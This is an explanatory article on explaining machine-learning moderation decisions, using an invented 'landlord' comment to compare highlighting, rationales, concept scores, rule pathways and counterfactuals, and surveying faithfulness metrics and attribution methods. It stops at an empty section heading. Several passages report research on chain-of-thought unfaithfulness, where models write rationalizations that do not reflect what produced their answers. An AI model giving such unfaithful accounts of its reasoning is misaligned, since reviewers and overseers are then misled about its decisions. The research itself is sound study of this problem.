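# Useful explanations of a model's decision: evidence, rules and decision boundaries versus fluent rationales

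## A model's decision and the person who reviews it

An explanation of a model's decision is an account of why a machine-learning model produced a particular output for a particular input, such as why it removed a comment, refused a loan or gave an essay a low grade. It may mark the words in the input that most influenced the decision, or give a reason in ordinary prose. Alternatively, it may list the properties the model detected and the rule that turned them into a decision, or identify the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Moderators, auditors, appeal handlers and the people affected read these explanations as reviewers, who must decide whether the decision should stand.

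Reviewers have plenty of decisions to look at. In the autumn of 2026, Meta's platforms restricted the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the No Kings protest coalition and a Florida Senate candidate. Each time, Meta blamed errors in its systems, as Wallace reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (2026). Meta also says that its newer AI moderation makes 13 percent fewer mistakes than human moderators do. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Dupré (2026) reports both that figure and complaints from Meta staff that the systems miss nuance and take down posts they shouldn't. Both could be true. Even if the systems make fewer mistakes on average, a reviewer still has to work out whether the decision on the screen is correct.

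### From input to outcome

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as "remove" and "keep". It gets there in stages. The comment goes in as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's layers convert the tokens into an internal representation, a long list of numbers, none of which comes with a label that a person could read. A final step turns that list into a score for each class. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *this-that-model-1.0*, give a typical version of this step for a small model that picks among declared options:

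p(j) = exp(w_j · h / τ) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h / τ)

Here h is the internal representation, w_j is a list of learned weights for option j, and the product w_j · h measures how well the two line up. The temperature τ is a constant that sharpens or flattens the result, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. If the products are 2 for "remove" and 0 for "keep", and τ is 1, then "remove" gets e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88.

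To turn a score of 0.88 into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the value at which the score triggers the outcome. The comment is removed if the threshold is 0.60 and stays up if it is 0.90, although the model's computation is the same in both cases. A lower threshold catches more real threats but also removes more innocent comments, and no threshold avoids this trade-off as long as the scores of threats and innocent comments overlap.

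The threshold can also determine whether a person sees the case. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) study "decision gates", software that accepts the model's top option when its probability reaches the threshold and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model or to a person. If the model assigns a wrong option a high enough probability, the gate accepts it without review.

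OpenAI's moderation service is a working example of scores in use. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it returns an overall flag, plus a separate flag and score for each of thirteen categories of harm. The guide that OpenAI publishes alongside it tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocks, and warns that policies built on them may need recalibration when the underlying model changes. So 0.60 is not a fixed quantity of threat. Nor are the scores equally good everywhere. On OpenAI's own test data, threatening harassment had the lowest result of the thirteen, 0.637 on a measure where 1 is perfect, while sexual content reached 0.950. (The measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends partly on how common each category is in the test set, so the gap is only a rough guide.)

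### When the verdict is text

A general language model can do the same job when someone gives it the comment and a policy and asks for a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models built for this, which take the policy and the content together and produce reasoning followed by a conclusion. OpenAI contrasts them with the traditional classifier, which isn't given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of examples that people labelled under it. With the newer models, an operator can rewrite the policy without retraining, although OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate.

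The reviewer sees "remove" but not the probability or the threshold behind it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a one-word verdict is usually whichever of "yes" and "no" is more probable. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* that this amounts to a threshold of 0.5 that nobody chose. They asked MedGemma-27B, a language model adapted for medicine, whether chest X-rays were free of abnormal findings, and in effect it answered "no" to every one. Yet its probabilities for "yes" separated the normal X-rays from the abnormal ones rather well, which a reviewer couldn't have learned from the written answers alone. With the threshold at 0.005, the model correctly identified 94.5 percent of the normal X-rays and 69.6 percent of the abnormal ones.

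*Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the yes/no verdict as a "one-bit degradation" of the underlying probability, because 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same word. An operator with access to the model can recover the probability by reading off the probabilities of the permitted answers or by training the model further as a classifier, as Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Jevidence*. Operators often lack that access, and Cheng, Dai and Sun report that most hosted models return no probabilities.

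Asking the model to state its own confidence is a partial remedy. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested this on 25 pairings of model and dataset, using models of the GPT-4o-mini generation. The stated confidence scores ranked cases surprisingly well but took only one to thirteen distinct values. An operator who wants to send the least confident 30 percent of cases to a human may therefore find no cut-off that selects that share.

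Text replies can also fail in a way that scores cannot, because they can be cut off. Cheng, Dai and Sun at first counted cut-off replies as wrong answers, which made one frontier model's accuracy on a task appear to be 20.8 percent when it was actually 90.9 percent. A moderation system would make the equivalent mistake if it removed a comment by default because the model's reply was cut off, and nothing in the comment's wording could explain the removal.

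### A comment that should have stayed up

In an invented example, a user posts, "My landlord told me 'people like you should be put down'. Is that legal?" and a moderation system removes the comment. The system first scores the text on three concepts, which are human-readable properties, and then uses those scores to decide. It gives the comment 0.92 for containing a threat, 0.81 for aiming it at a person or group, and 0.35 for being reported speech. Its rule removes a comment if threat and aim both score at least 0.60 and reported speech scores below 0.50.

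The removal is a mistake because the writer is reporting a threat that somebody made to them, not making one, and is asking about the law. The rule has an exception for this, but it didn't apply because the reported-speech score was too low.

Real policies have similar exceptions. Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy bans threats of violence but allows users to share them to raise awareness or condemn them. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) breaks moderation policies down into small rules about content, context and justification, where a justification can change the effect of another rule, as reported speech does in the invented system.

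Automated systems have made this mistake before. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could tell people who use harmful words from people who mention them in order to object. GPT-4 mistook 20 percent of the replies to hate speech for uses. Across hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the replies where it had missed the distinction, compared with 4.5 percent where it had got it right. GPT-4 and its error rates are long out of date, but the link between the two errors still applies to the landlord comment, where one misjudgement about quotation is enough to make the whole decision wrong.

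People make the same mistake. *United States posts discussing abortion* (2023), a decision by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation, examines three posts that attributed violent words to the writers' political opponents ("we'll just kill you instead"). A classifier flagged all three, and six of the seven human reviewers who then looked at them saw death threats. The Board thought none of the posts was ambiguous. It has since taken up four more removals, all of rhetorical threats against authorities that users in four countries posted in July and August 2025.

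### Five explanations of the removal

Suppose a reviewer opens the landlord case and sees the words "put down" highlighted in yellow. Token highlighting marks the input words with the largest measured influence on the output. Here it shows which phrase triggered the system's decision, but the same phrase might be highlighted if the writer had made the threat themselves. The clues that the system made a mistake are the words "My landlord told me" and the quotation marks, which aren't highlighted. A careful reviewer will notice them anyway by reading the comment.

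The reviewer might instead see a written reason, called a rationale, such as "The comment threatens a group with violence." This rationale is fluent and sounds like the policy, but it is wrong because the comment is quoting the landlord's threat. Nothing in the sentence hints at the error, so a reviewer in a hurry could easily approve the decision. A reviewer who checks the rationale against the comment will object, but still won't know whether the system missed the quotation or detected it and gave it too little weight.

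The concept scores are harder to read but more specific. A reviewer can quickly see that a reported-speech score of 0.35 looks oddly low for a comment that opens with "My landlord told me". The scores alone don't show whether the 0.35 affected the decision, since this platform may remove threats whether or not somebody is quoting them.

For that the reviewer needs the rule pathway, the sequence of conditions that were met or not met on the way to the decision:

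| Concept | Score | Condition for removal | Met? | Change that would reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.92 | at least 0.60 | yes | a fall of more than 0.32 |
| Aimed at a person or group | 0.81 | at least 0.60 | yes | a fall of more than 0.21 |
| Reported speech | 0.35 | below 0.50 | yes | a rise of at least 0.15 |

All three conditions were met, so the comment was removed. The pathway shows that the error was in the score used for the exception, not in the rule. The rule would have kept the comment if that score had been correct.

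The last column gives a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar case that would have received a different decision. The smallest change is to the reported-speech score, so the reviewer might read: "The comment would have stayed up with a reported-speech score of 0.50 instead of 0.35." Calling this change the smallest assumes that 0.15 on one scale is comparable with 0.21 on another, which may not be true. The explanation directs the reviewer to the score where a small error could most easily have changed the decision. It doesn't show that 0.35 was wrong, so the reviewer still has to check the score against the comment.

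### Where an explanation comes from

The example isn't a fair basis for ranking the five, because it favors some of them by design. The concept scores and the pathway do well partly because the invented system computes its removals from them, and many deployed systems don't compute anything similar.

A built-in explanation comes from the decision process itself. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate process, which may have no more information about the model than an outside observer has. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) calls the two "introspective" and "post-hoc rationalisation". It argues that the difference matters because infinitely many explanations fit any finite set of decisions, but only one matches the process that produced them. A post-hoc explanation can therefore agree with every case that anyone has checked and fail on the next.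 The person reading an explanation may be unable to tell which kind it is.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) notes that highlighting is usually post-hoc. One common method deletes or masks words one at a time and measures how much the output changes. A nearest change may or may not be post-hoc. In the table, it follows from the rule by subtraction, but with an opaque model, someone would have to find it by testing altered comments until the outcome flipped.

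Whether a rationale could have influenced a decision depends on which came first. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) first gets a model's moderation decision, then asks in a later turn for two or three sentences of explanation and some verbatim quotes from the policy. That explanation cannot have contributed to the decision, which already existed. Sun calls this order predict-then-explain and contrasts it with explain-then-predict, where the model writes the explanation first and draws on it for its answer. The gpt-oss-safeguard models work in roughly the second way. An explanation written first can influence the answer but doesn't always do so, which is one reason researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what produced the decision) from its plausibility (how convincing people find it).

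Built-in explanations also stop at some level of detail. The pathway fully explains the step from 0.35 to removal, but it doesn't explain at all how the comment's words led to 0.35, a step that runs through the unlabelled numbers of the internal representation. Printing all of those numbers would technically count as a built-in explanation too, as Sheh and Monteath concede, but it wouldn't help anyone.

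### Three jobs for a reviewer

How much an explanation of the model's decision matters depends on the reviewer's job. A moderator has to decide whether the comment should be allowed. The comment and the policy may be enough for that, and a moderator could restore the landlord comment while knowing nothing about the model. An engineer or auditor has to find the fault so that the system doesn't keep removing comments that quote a threat. Somebody also has to answer the person affected, who would like to know what they did wrong and what they can say in reply.

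The abortion posts show that a company can reverse a wrong decision without finding out what caused it. Meta restored the posts after the Oversight Board selected them for review. It also ran a root-cause analysis of each removal and blamed human error every time, but it could not explain why six of the seven reviewers had erred, because it does not require reviewers to record their reasons. The Board was not satisfied that the mistakes were outliers and asked for the data.

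An explanation that is useful for one job may not be useful for another. The method that Cheng, Geuter and colleagues propose looks for passages that are evidence for the right answer, rather than passages that influenced the model, and it can find them even when the model answered wrongly. A similar tool that worked on phrases might well mark "My landlord told me", which would give the moderator what they needed. An engineer who took the same mark as a record of what caused the removal would look for the fault in the wrong place.

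Sheh and Monteath hold that an explanation meant to give users a good experience need not be built-in, and that one users will understand or accept may even work better. They require built-in explanations for forensic and compliance work. But someone who has just had a comment removed or a loan refused often wants both to understand the decision and perhaps to contest it. The explanation "The comment threatens a group with violence" is easy to understand, and a user could reasonably reply, "No, I was quoting my landlord." A less confident user, though, might come to believe they had broken the rule.

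## What an explanation is supposed to do

Before anyone can call an explanation good, they have to decide what it is for. Researchers mostly use four criteria, and each one compares the explanation with something different:

| Criterion | What it measures | What a tester compares the explanation with |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the decision | the model's own computation |
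| Plausibility | how convincing people find the explanation | readers' opinions |
| Simulatability | how much the explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on related inputs | the model's other outputs |
| Verifiability | how much the explanation helps a reader tell correct outputs from incorrect ones | the correct answers |

An explanation can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, and a reviewer who confuses them can make serious mistakes.

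### Convincing people and describing the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept conflating faithfulness and plausibility. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.) They describe a system in which a separate text generator learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to write plausible explanations, but nothing in its training connects them to the model's computation, so they may not be faithful.

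Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case, since an obviously silly one would at least make the judge hesitate.

An explanation of the decision on the landlord comment could mislead in the same way. Suppose the rationale had been "Our rules don't allow users to repeat threats, even in quotation marks." Plenty of people would believe that, since a platform could easily have such a rule. But this platform already makes an exception for quoted threats, so the user would waste the appeal arguing for one.

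An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. "The system scored this comment 0.35 for reported speech" is accurate but sounds absurd. The absurdity comes from the system's mistake, so it can help a developer find that mistake. Faithful explanations of bad decisions will often sound bad, and a developer who revises explanations until readers like them may remove the evidence of what went wrong.

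Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human ratings out of any test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to rate an explanation wouldn't need one. Plausibility also depends on the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that technical vocabulary may convince a layperson of a diagnosis while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning behind it.

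### Predicting what the model will do next

If an explanation really describes how a model decides, a reader ought to be able to use it to predict other decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test. A language model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees a slightly different question and guesses how the first model will answer it. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers summarize the difference as the normalized simulatability gain:

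gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right 80 percent of the time without the explanations and 86 percent with them. The gain is (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30 percent of the predictor's errors. The same six-point improvement from 50 percent would give a gain of only 0.12, because the predictor started with far more errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative number means the explanations misled the predictor. Small changes in accuracy can swing the measure widely when the predictor hardly needs help. For example, a drop from 98 to 97 percent gives a gain of −0.50.

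One of their cases shows how a plausible explanation can fail this test. GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. Anyone relying on that principle would have predicted that the model would continue straight again, but it swerved.

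Mayne and colleagues use the gain as a measure of faithfulness. That is reasonable up to a point, but an unfaithful explanation can also produce a gain. Suppose an auditor says that the invented moderation system removes every threat aimed at somebody, whether or not the writer is quoting. The auditor tests this on ten comments that quote threats. Their reported-speech scores all happen to fall between 0.20 and 0.45, so the system removes all ten, as predicted. The explanation is still false, because the system has an exception for quotation and would keep a comment that scored 0.50. An engineer who believed the auditor would try to add an exception that the system already has.

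A faithful explanation can still be a poor guide to a model's other answers. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work, in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. The explanation may be true, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether the model will also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that depends on what weight the model assigns to the bill. To limit this problem, Mayne and colleagues took their related questions from real datasets and had most of them differ from the original in at most two features. A simulatability score therefore depends on which related inputs the tester picks, so a reviewer who sees one should ask which inputs were used.

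### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An explanation can help someone predict a model's decisions without helping them tell when those decisions are wrong. For example, a lender's explanation might let an applicant predict every refusal ("the model refuses anyone who earns less than 30,000") without showing which rejected applicants would have repaid the loan.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for this called balanced verifiability. Simple accuracy can be high even for readers who ignore the explanations. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a reader who accepts every answer is also right 90 percent of the time. To correct for this, Zhu and colleagues sort the model's answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is correct and whether a reader judges it correctly without seeing the explanation. They then calculate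 the share of answers in each group that a reader judges correctly with the explanation. Balanced verifiability is the unweighted average of the four shares.

The table shows this calculation for two readers who get nothing from the explanations. One accepts every answer that comes with an explanation, and the other never changes their mind after reading one.

| The model's answer | Reader's judgement without the explanation | Share judged correctly by a reader who accepts everything | Share judged correctly by a reader who never changes their mind |
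|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 1 | 1 |
| correct | mistaken | 1 | 0 |
| incorrect | correct | 0 | 1 |
| incorrect | mistaken | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both score (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.5, which is also what a reader would get by tossing a coin. To score higher, the explanation has to correct more of the reader's mistakes than it introduces. The measure requires somebody to know the correct answers, which is easy for arithmetic and harder for a comment on which two careful moderators might disagree.

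Verifiability doesn't require faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional highlighting tool that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the highlighted commas unconvincing, reject those answers and perform better. The tool is useful, even though its marks have nothing to do with what influenced the model. Conversely, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses the example of printing all the weights of a large linear model, which is faithful but gives a reader no practical way to check an answer.

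### The trouble with measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to measure because nobody has a readable record of a large model's reasoning to compare an explanation with. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) states that existing metrics are proxies because this ground truth is missing.

The proxies can contradict each other even when applied correctly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for three common proxies, including two that apply to highlighted words. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's score when a tester keeps only the highlighted words, and a small fall counts as faithful. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the tester deletes those words, and a large fall counts as faithful.

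Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favor different explanations. Suppose a model gives an invented comment, "I will kill you. I will shoot you", a threat score of 0.90. One explanation highlights "kill". That word scores 0.80 on its own, so sufficiency is a very good 0.10. Deleting it lowers the comment's score only to 0.88, because "shoot" is still there, so comprehensiveness is a very poor 0.02. Another explanation highlights both uses of "you". Those words alone score 0.05, so sufficiency is a poor 0.85. Without them, the comment no longer threatens anyone in particular and its score falls to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is a good 0.50.

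Shanklin and colleagues think "faithful" leaves several choices open: what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They therefore don't conclude that one of the measures must be broken. Instead, whoever picks a measure has to justify those choices by the setting. That seems right, so a reviewer can learn very little from a faithfulness score without a description of the test.

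Other researchers have tested the metrics themselves, which requires explanations whose faithfulness is already known, and one way to get these is to have experts label them. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two specialists label more than 1,000 chains of thought (the text that a language model writes before its answer). The specialists couldn't see the model's internal process, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or evidence chosen to suit the answer. They found 185 correct answers with unfaithful reasoning and 189 wrong answers with faithful reasoning, together close to a third of all cases. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model reached it through the reasoning it wrote.

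Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, checked several metrics against the labels in the released version of this data. One standard metric deletes the steps of a chain of thought one at a time and measures how much the answer's probability changes. Large changes are supposed to indicate faithful reasoning. The metric scored 0.349, where 0.5 is chance, so it usually rated the unfaithful reasoning as more faithful. The researchers suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again with a step missing, while a rationalization written to fit one answer no longer supports it. For wrong answers, they couldn't detect that any of the metrics did better than chance. A language model prompted to judge the reasoning did better, but it too was weaker on wrong answers (0.679), where reviewers would want it to be stronger, than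 on right ones (0.830).

Jacovi and Goldberg would object to the expert labels, since people who judge faithfulness by reading the text may be judging plausibility instead. The objection has force, but it doesn't explain why Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal in a second set of cases. They labelled those cases by whether a hint had changed the model's answer, rather than by anyone's opinion of the text.

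Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid expert labels by making two versions of a model, one edited to give Berlin as the capital of France and the other to give London. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is therefore faithful to the Berlin version and unfaithful to the London version. A good metric should score the Berlin explanation higher than the London one for the Berlin version.

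None of the seven metrics, tested on four tasks with two small models, consistently beat the 50 percent expected from guessing. The most reliable one, which rewords the chain of thought and checks whether the answer stays the same, clearly beat guessing in five of eight measurements. Another, which replaces the chain of thought with dots, picked the faithful explanation on a fact-checking task 82 percent of the time with one model and 28 percent with the other. Some of the failures may be due to the experiment rather than the metrics. On one task the edits often didn't seem to work, which would leave little or no difference to detect. Metrics that return only "faithful" or "unfaithful" also did very badly, partly because they often give two explanations the same result and a tie counts as a miss. Still, a metric that can drop from 82 to 28 percent when the model changes is a poor basis for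 telling a refused applicant that an explanation is faithful.

Faithfulness is still a useful idea. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that testers would always find a counterexample to any method, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes. They proposed asking instead whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or group of inputs. In the landlord case, an engineer doesn't need a proxy and can change the reported-speech score from 0.35 to 0.50 and run the rule again. This directly tests the step from score to removal, but not the score itself. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even designs described by their developers as inherently interpretable need this sort of check, because that description is only a claim until someone tests it.

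### Naming a factor and saying how it counted

Two equally faithful explanations can differ greatly in how much useful information they give a reviewer. Sheh and Monteath separate "attribute identity" explanations, which name the attributes the model used, from "attribute use" explanations, which also describe how the model used them. Highlighting "put down" only names an attribute, while "The system removed the comment because reported speech scored 0.35, below the limit of 0.50" also describes how the system used one.

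Someone who wants to object to a decision needs more than a list of the main factors behind it. A borrower who is refused a loan and told that "income and time in your job were the main factors" doesn't know whether the income was too low, whether the lender had the wrong figure, or whether a longer time in the job would have made up for a low income. "You earn less than 30,000 and have been in your job for less than two years" gives the borrower two facts to check against a payslip and a contract.

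According to Sheh and Monteath, an explanation generally reaches the level of attribute use if it includes information about the model's decision boundary, the points at which the decision changes. This information may come from the model itself or from someone trying different inputs, so an attribute-use explanation can be post-hoc.

A precise account of how a model decides isn't always readable. Sheh and Monteath take the boundary y = x, which might represent a lender that refuses anyone whose debts exceed their income. A standard decision tree tests one quantity at a time against a fixed number, so it can't express "debts exceed income". It has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase of small rules, such as "income below 20,000 and debts above 20,000", then the same for 25,000, and so on. The tree does apply each rule, but a borrower reading them would struggle to find the simple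 idea behind them.

### What it takes to call something an explanation

Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that prediction, rationale generation and explanation are being confused. Prediction means getting the decision right. Rationale generation means writing a coherent and believable reason for it. Explanation means giving an account that tracks what actually produced or shaped the decision. Success at the first two doesn't establish the third, even though a fluent reason attached to a correct prediction looks a lot like an explanation.

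Wang is writing about language models that explain human decisions, such as which gambles people accept. Suppose a model predicts those choices well and writes that people are averse to losses. Wang's standard of evidence for calling this an explanation has four parts:

1. Specify the target. Here it would be sensitivity to losses in particular, as distinct from a general dislike of risk.
2. Rule out weaker rivals. A program that sees the choice and then attaches a textbook reason to it might produce the same sentence.
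3. Use evidence that suits the target. A researcher could reframe the same outcomes as losses instead of gains and see whether people's choices change as the account implies.
4. Limit the claim to the task, the population and the level of analysis that the researcher tested.

With a moderation model, the thing to explain is instead the model's own decision. The same standard still applies quite well, and the test against weaker rivals is especially revealing. Anyone who saw the landlord comment and the word "remove" could write "The comment threatens a group with violence" without any access to the system. The sentence may be accurate, but it is no evidence of why the system removed the comment.

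### The case for caring less about faithfulness

Fok and Weld would say that much of this worry is irrelevant to a person who has to make a decision with a model's advice. They argue that an explanation helps such a person only as far as it lets them verify the answer. In their best example, the model's answer is that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and its explanation is a drawing of that route. The reader can trace the route and see whether it runs through a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. This check works regardless of whether the model found its answer by following that route.

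The theory fits a body of results that had looked confusing. Fok and Weld list 29 tests from earlier studies of people deciding with a model's advice. In the five where the explanation made the answer checkable, person and model together beat either one alone. In 21 of the others they didn't, and in the remaining three they did just as well when people saw only the model's answer and confidence. (Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations made answers checkable, and the results were already published, so this is support for the theory rather than an independent test of it.)

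Explanations of the same form can differ in how much they prove. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can prove where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't prove that a review is positive if the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld are surely right about a moderator with the landlord comment on the screen, since a pointer to "My landlord told me" would be enough. But they acknowledge two limits to their argument. It covers individual decisions and leaves out auditing and debugging, where they accept that faithful explanations may well be useful. It also gives little reason to expect explanations to help when none could make the answer checkable, as with a prediction that somebody will commit another crime.

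Herrewijnen and colleagues emphasize whether people can act on an explanation. They describe language models' explanations of their own outputs as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially very useful. The most faithful explanations are often too technical for the people who need them, while a reason in ordinary language at least gives a patient or an applicant somewhere to start. They suggest treating such a reason as an argument for people to evaluate rather than a report on the model's reasoning. For instance, a medical model could set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

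The same paper also says that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and it calls actionability a complement to faithfulness rather than a substitute. Those two positions are in some tension. A moderator can weigh a good argument wherever it came from, and so can a doctor assessing a patient's symptoms. Requiring faithfulness makes more sense for actions that depend on what the model did, such as repairing the system or appealing on the ground that it ignored the quotation marks.

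### Four conditions of challenge

A reviewer who wants to challenge a decision through its explanation needs something from each of these lines of work. The four conditions below summarize the sources' combined requirements, though no source proposes them as a set.

1. The explanation makes a specific claim. This is Wang's demand for a target, and without it there is nothing definite to deny.
2. The model used what the explanation names. This is faithfulness, and without it the reviewer may refute a reason that played no part in the decision.
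3. The reviewer can check the claim. Fok and Weld ask this of the model's answer, and here it applies to the reason as well.
4. If the claim is false, the effect on the decision is known. This takes an attribute-use explanation in Sheh and Monteath's sense, because the name of a factor doesn't reveal what would happen if the model had got that factor wrong.

In the landlord case, "reported speech scored 0.35, below the limit of 0.50" meets all four. The claim is specific, and the system uses that score to decide removals. The reviewer can compare the score with the comment, and a corrected score of 0.50 or more would have kept the comment up. "The comment threatens a group with violence" is specific enough to deny, and anyone can check it against the comment. But the reviewer doesn't know whether the system relied on it in that form, or what would follow if it were false.

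An explanation that meets the conditions can be challenged, but the challenge may fail because the claim is true or the error is too small to change the decision. If the reviewer showed that the score for aiming the threat at a person or group should have been 0.70 instead of 0.81, the explanation would have contained a mistake, but the removal would stand because 0.70 is still above the limit of 0.60.

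## What highlighted words show about a decision

To highlight "put down" in the landlord comment, a program must first score each word's influence on the decision. Several methods can produce these scores, and they measure different things, so two highlights of the same decision can differ even if neither program has a bug.

### How a program scores words

The cheapest numbers are ones that the model has already calculated. Many language models use attention, a step that blends the internal representations of the words into a weighted sum. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, describe how this works in a simple classifier. The model scores each word's representation, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and computes

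h = α_1 · h_1 + α_2 · h_2 + … + α_n · h_n

where h_t is the representation of word t and α_t is its weight. The model then calculates its prediction from h. An attention highlight colors the words with the largest weights. The catch is that h_t usually contains information from the surrounding words too, so a large weight on "down" may partly reflect "people like you".

The gradient for a word is the slope of the model's output with respect to the numbers that represent that word, so it measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in them. It can be close to zero even for a word that matters a lot. For example, if a comment contains five threats and already scores 0.99, a small change to any one of them hardly moves the score.

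Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, get around this by starting from a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of information. For text, the baseline can be a set of zeros in place of the words' representations. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x and adds up the slopes along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + s(x − b))/∂x_i ds

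The results for all the words add up to the model's score for the comment minus its score for the baseline, a property called completeness.

Other methods need no access to the model's internals. For LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make thousands of copies of a text with random words missing and have the model score each copy. They then fit a simple formula g, in which each word that is present adds a fixed amount, by minimizing

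Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the model's score for copy z, and π(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. The fixed amounts become the highlights, and a limit on the number of words keeps the result readable.

Shapley values come from game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the model's score when that word is added to the comment, taken over every possible order of adding the words one at a time. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular SHAP method on this idea. They showed that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up a value for each feature, only Shapley values have a particular set of desirable properties. Even so, Shapley values leave out much about what mattered to the prediction, as a very small example shows.

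### Two words and three rules

Suppose a toy model looks only for the words "put" and "down". It gives a comment 0 if neither is present and 1 if both are. Its rule could be AND (the score is 1 only if both words are present), OR (one word is enough) or the average of the two (each word adds a half). To find the Shapley value of "put", take the change in score when "put" arrives first, take the change when it arrives second, and average them:

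| Rule | Change when "put" arrives first | Change when "put" arrives second | Shapley value of "put" | Score after deleting one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |

The value of "down" is also 1/2 under all three rules, so the highlighting is identical. Yet deleting one word lowers the score to 0 under the first rule, leaves it at 1 under the second and halves it under the third. The two values must add up to 1, and the words are interchangeable within each rule, so each word gets 1/2. The rules differ only in the scores they give to one word alone, and averaging removes that difference.

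Integrated gradients also give each word 1/2 if we write the rules as the smooth functions ab, a + b − ab and (a + b)/2. The ordinary gradient distinguishes the rules, with slopes of 1, 0 and 1/2 when both words are present, and so does deleting each word in turn. But under OR, both methods give each word zero, so a reader would see no highlights and might conclude that neither word mattered, although either was enough by itself.

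Highlighting "put down" in the landlord comment likewise shows a reviewer the words but not the rule. The system might remove every comment containing the phrase, including one about a vet and a sick dog. It might remove only comments that aim the phrase at people. Or, like the invented system, it might also make an exception for quotations. A user who guessed the first rule would complain about a crude keyword filter, but the complaint that could succeed is about the quotation.

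Highlights are also bad at showing a reviewer that a phrase had too little influence, because they mark the words that strongly affected the decision. Deleting "My landlord told me" would, if anything, lower the reported-speech score, and the system would still remove the comment. A deletion test on the removal would therefore leave that phrase unhighlighted, even though the error was that the phrase had no influence.

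One remedy is to score combinations, as in the methods Sun describes for pairs of words or pairs of phrases, because scores for single words don't show how words work together. In the toy example, the combined score is the score for both words, minus the score for each word alone, plus the score for neither. It differs for each rule: 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average. Pair scores are harder to read, though, since the 14 words of the landlord comment form 91 pairs.

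### The dispute over attention

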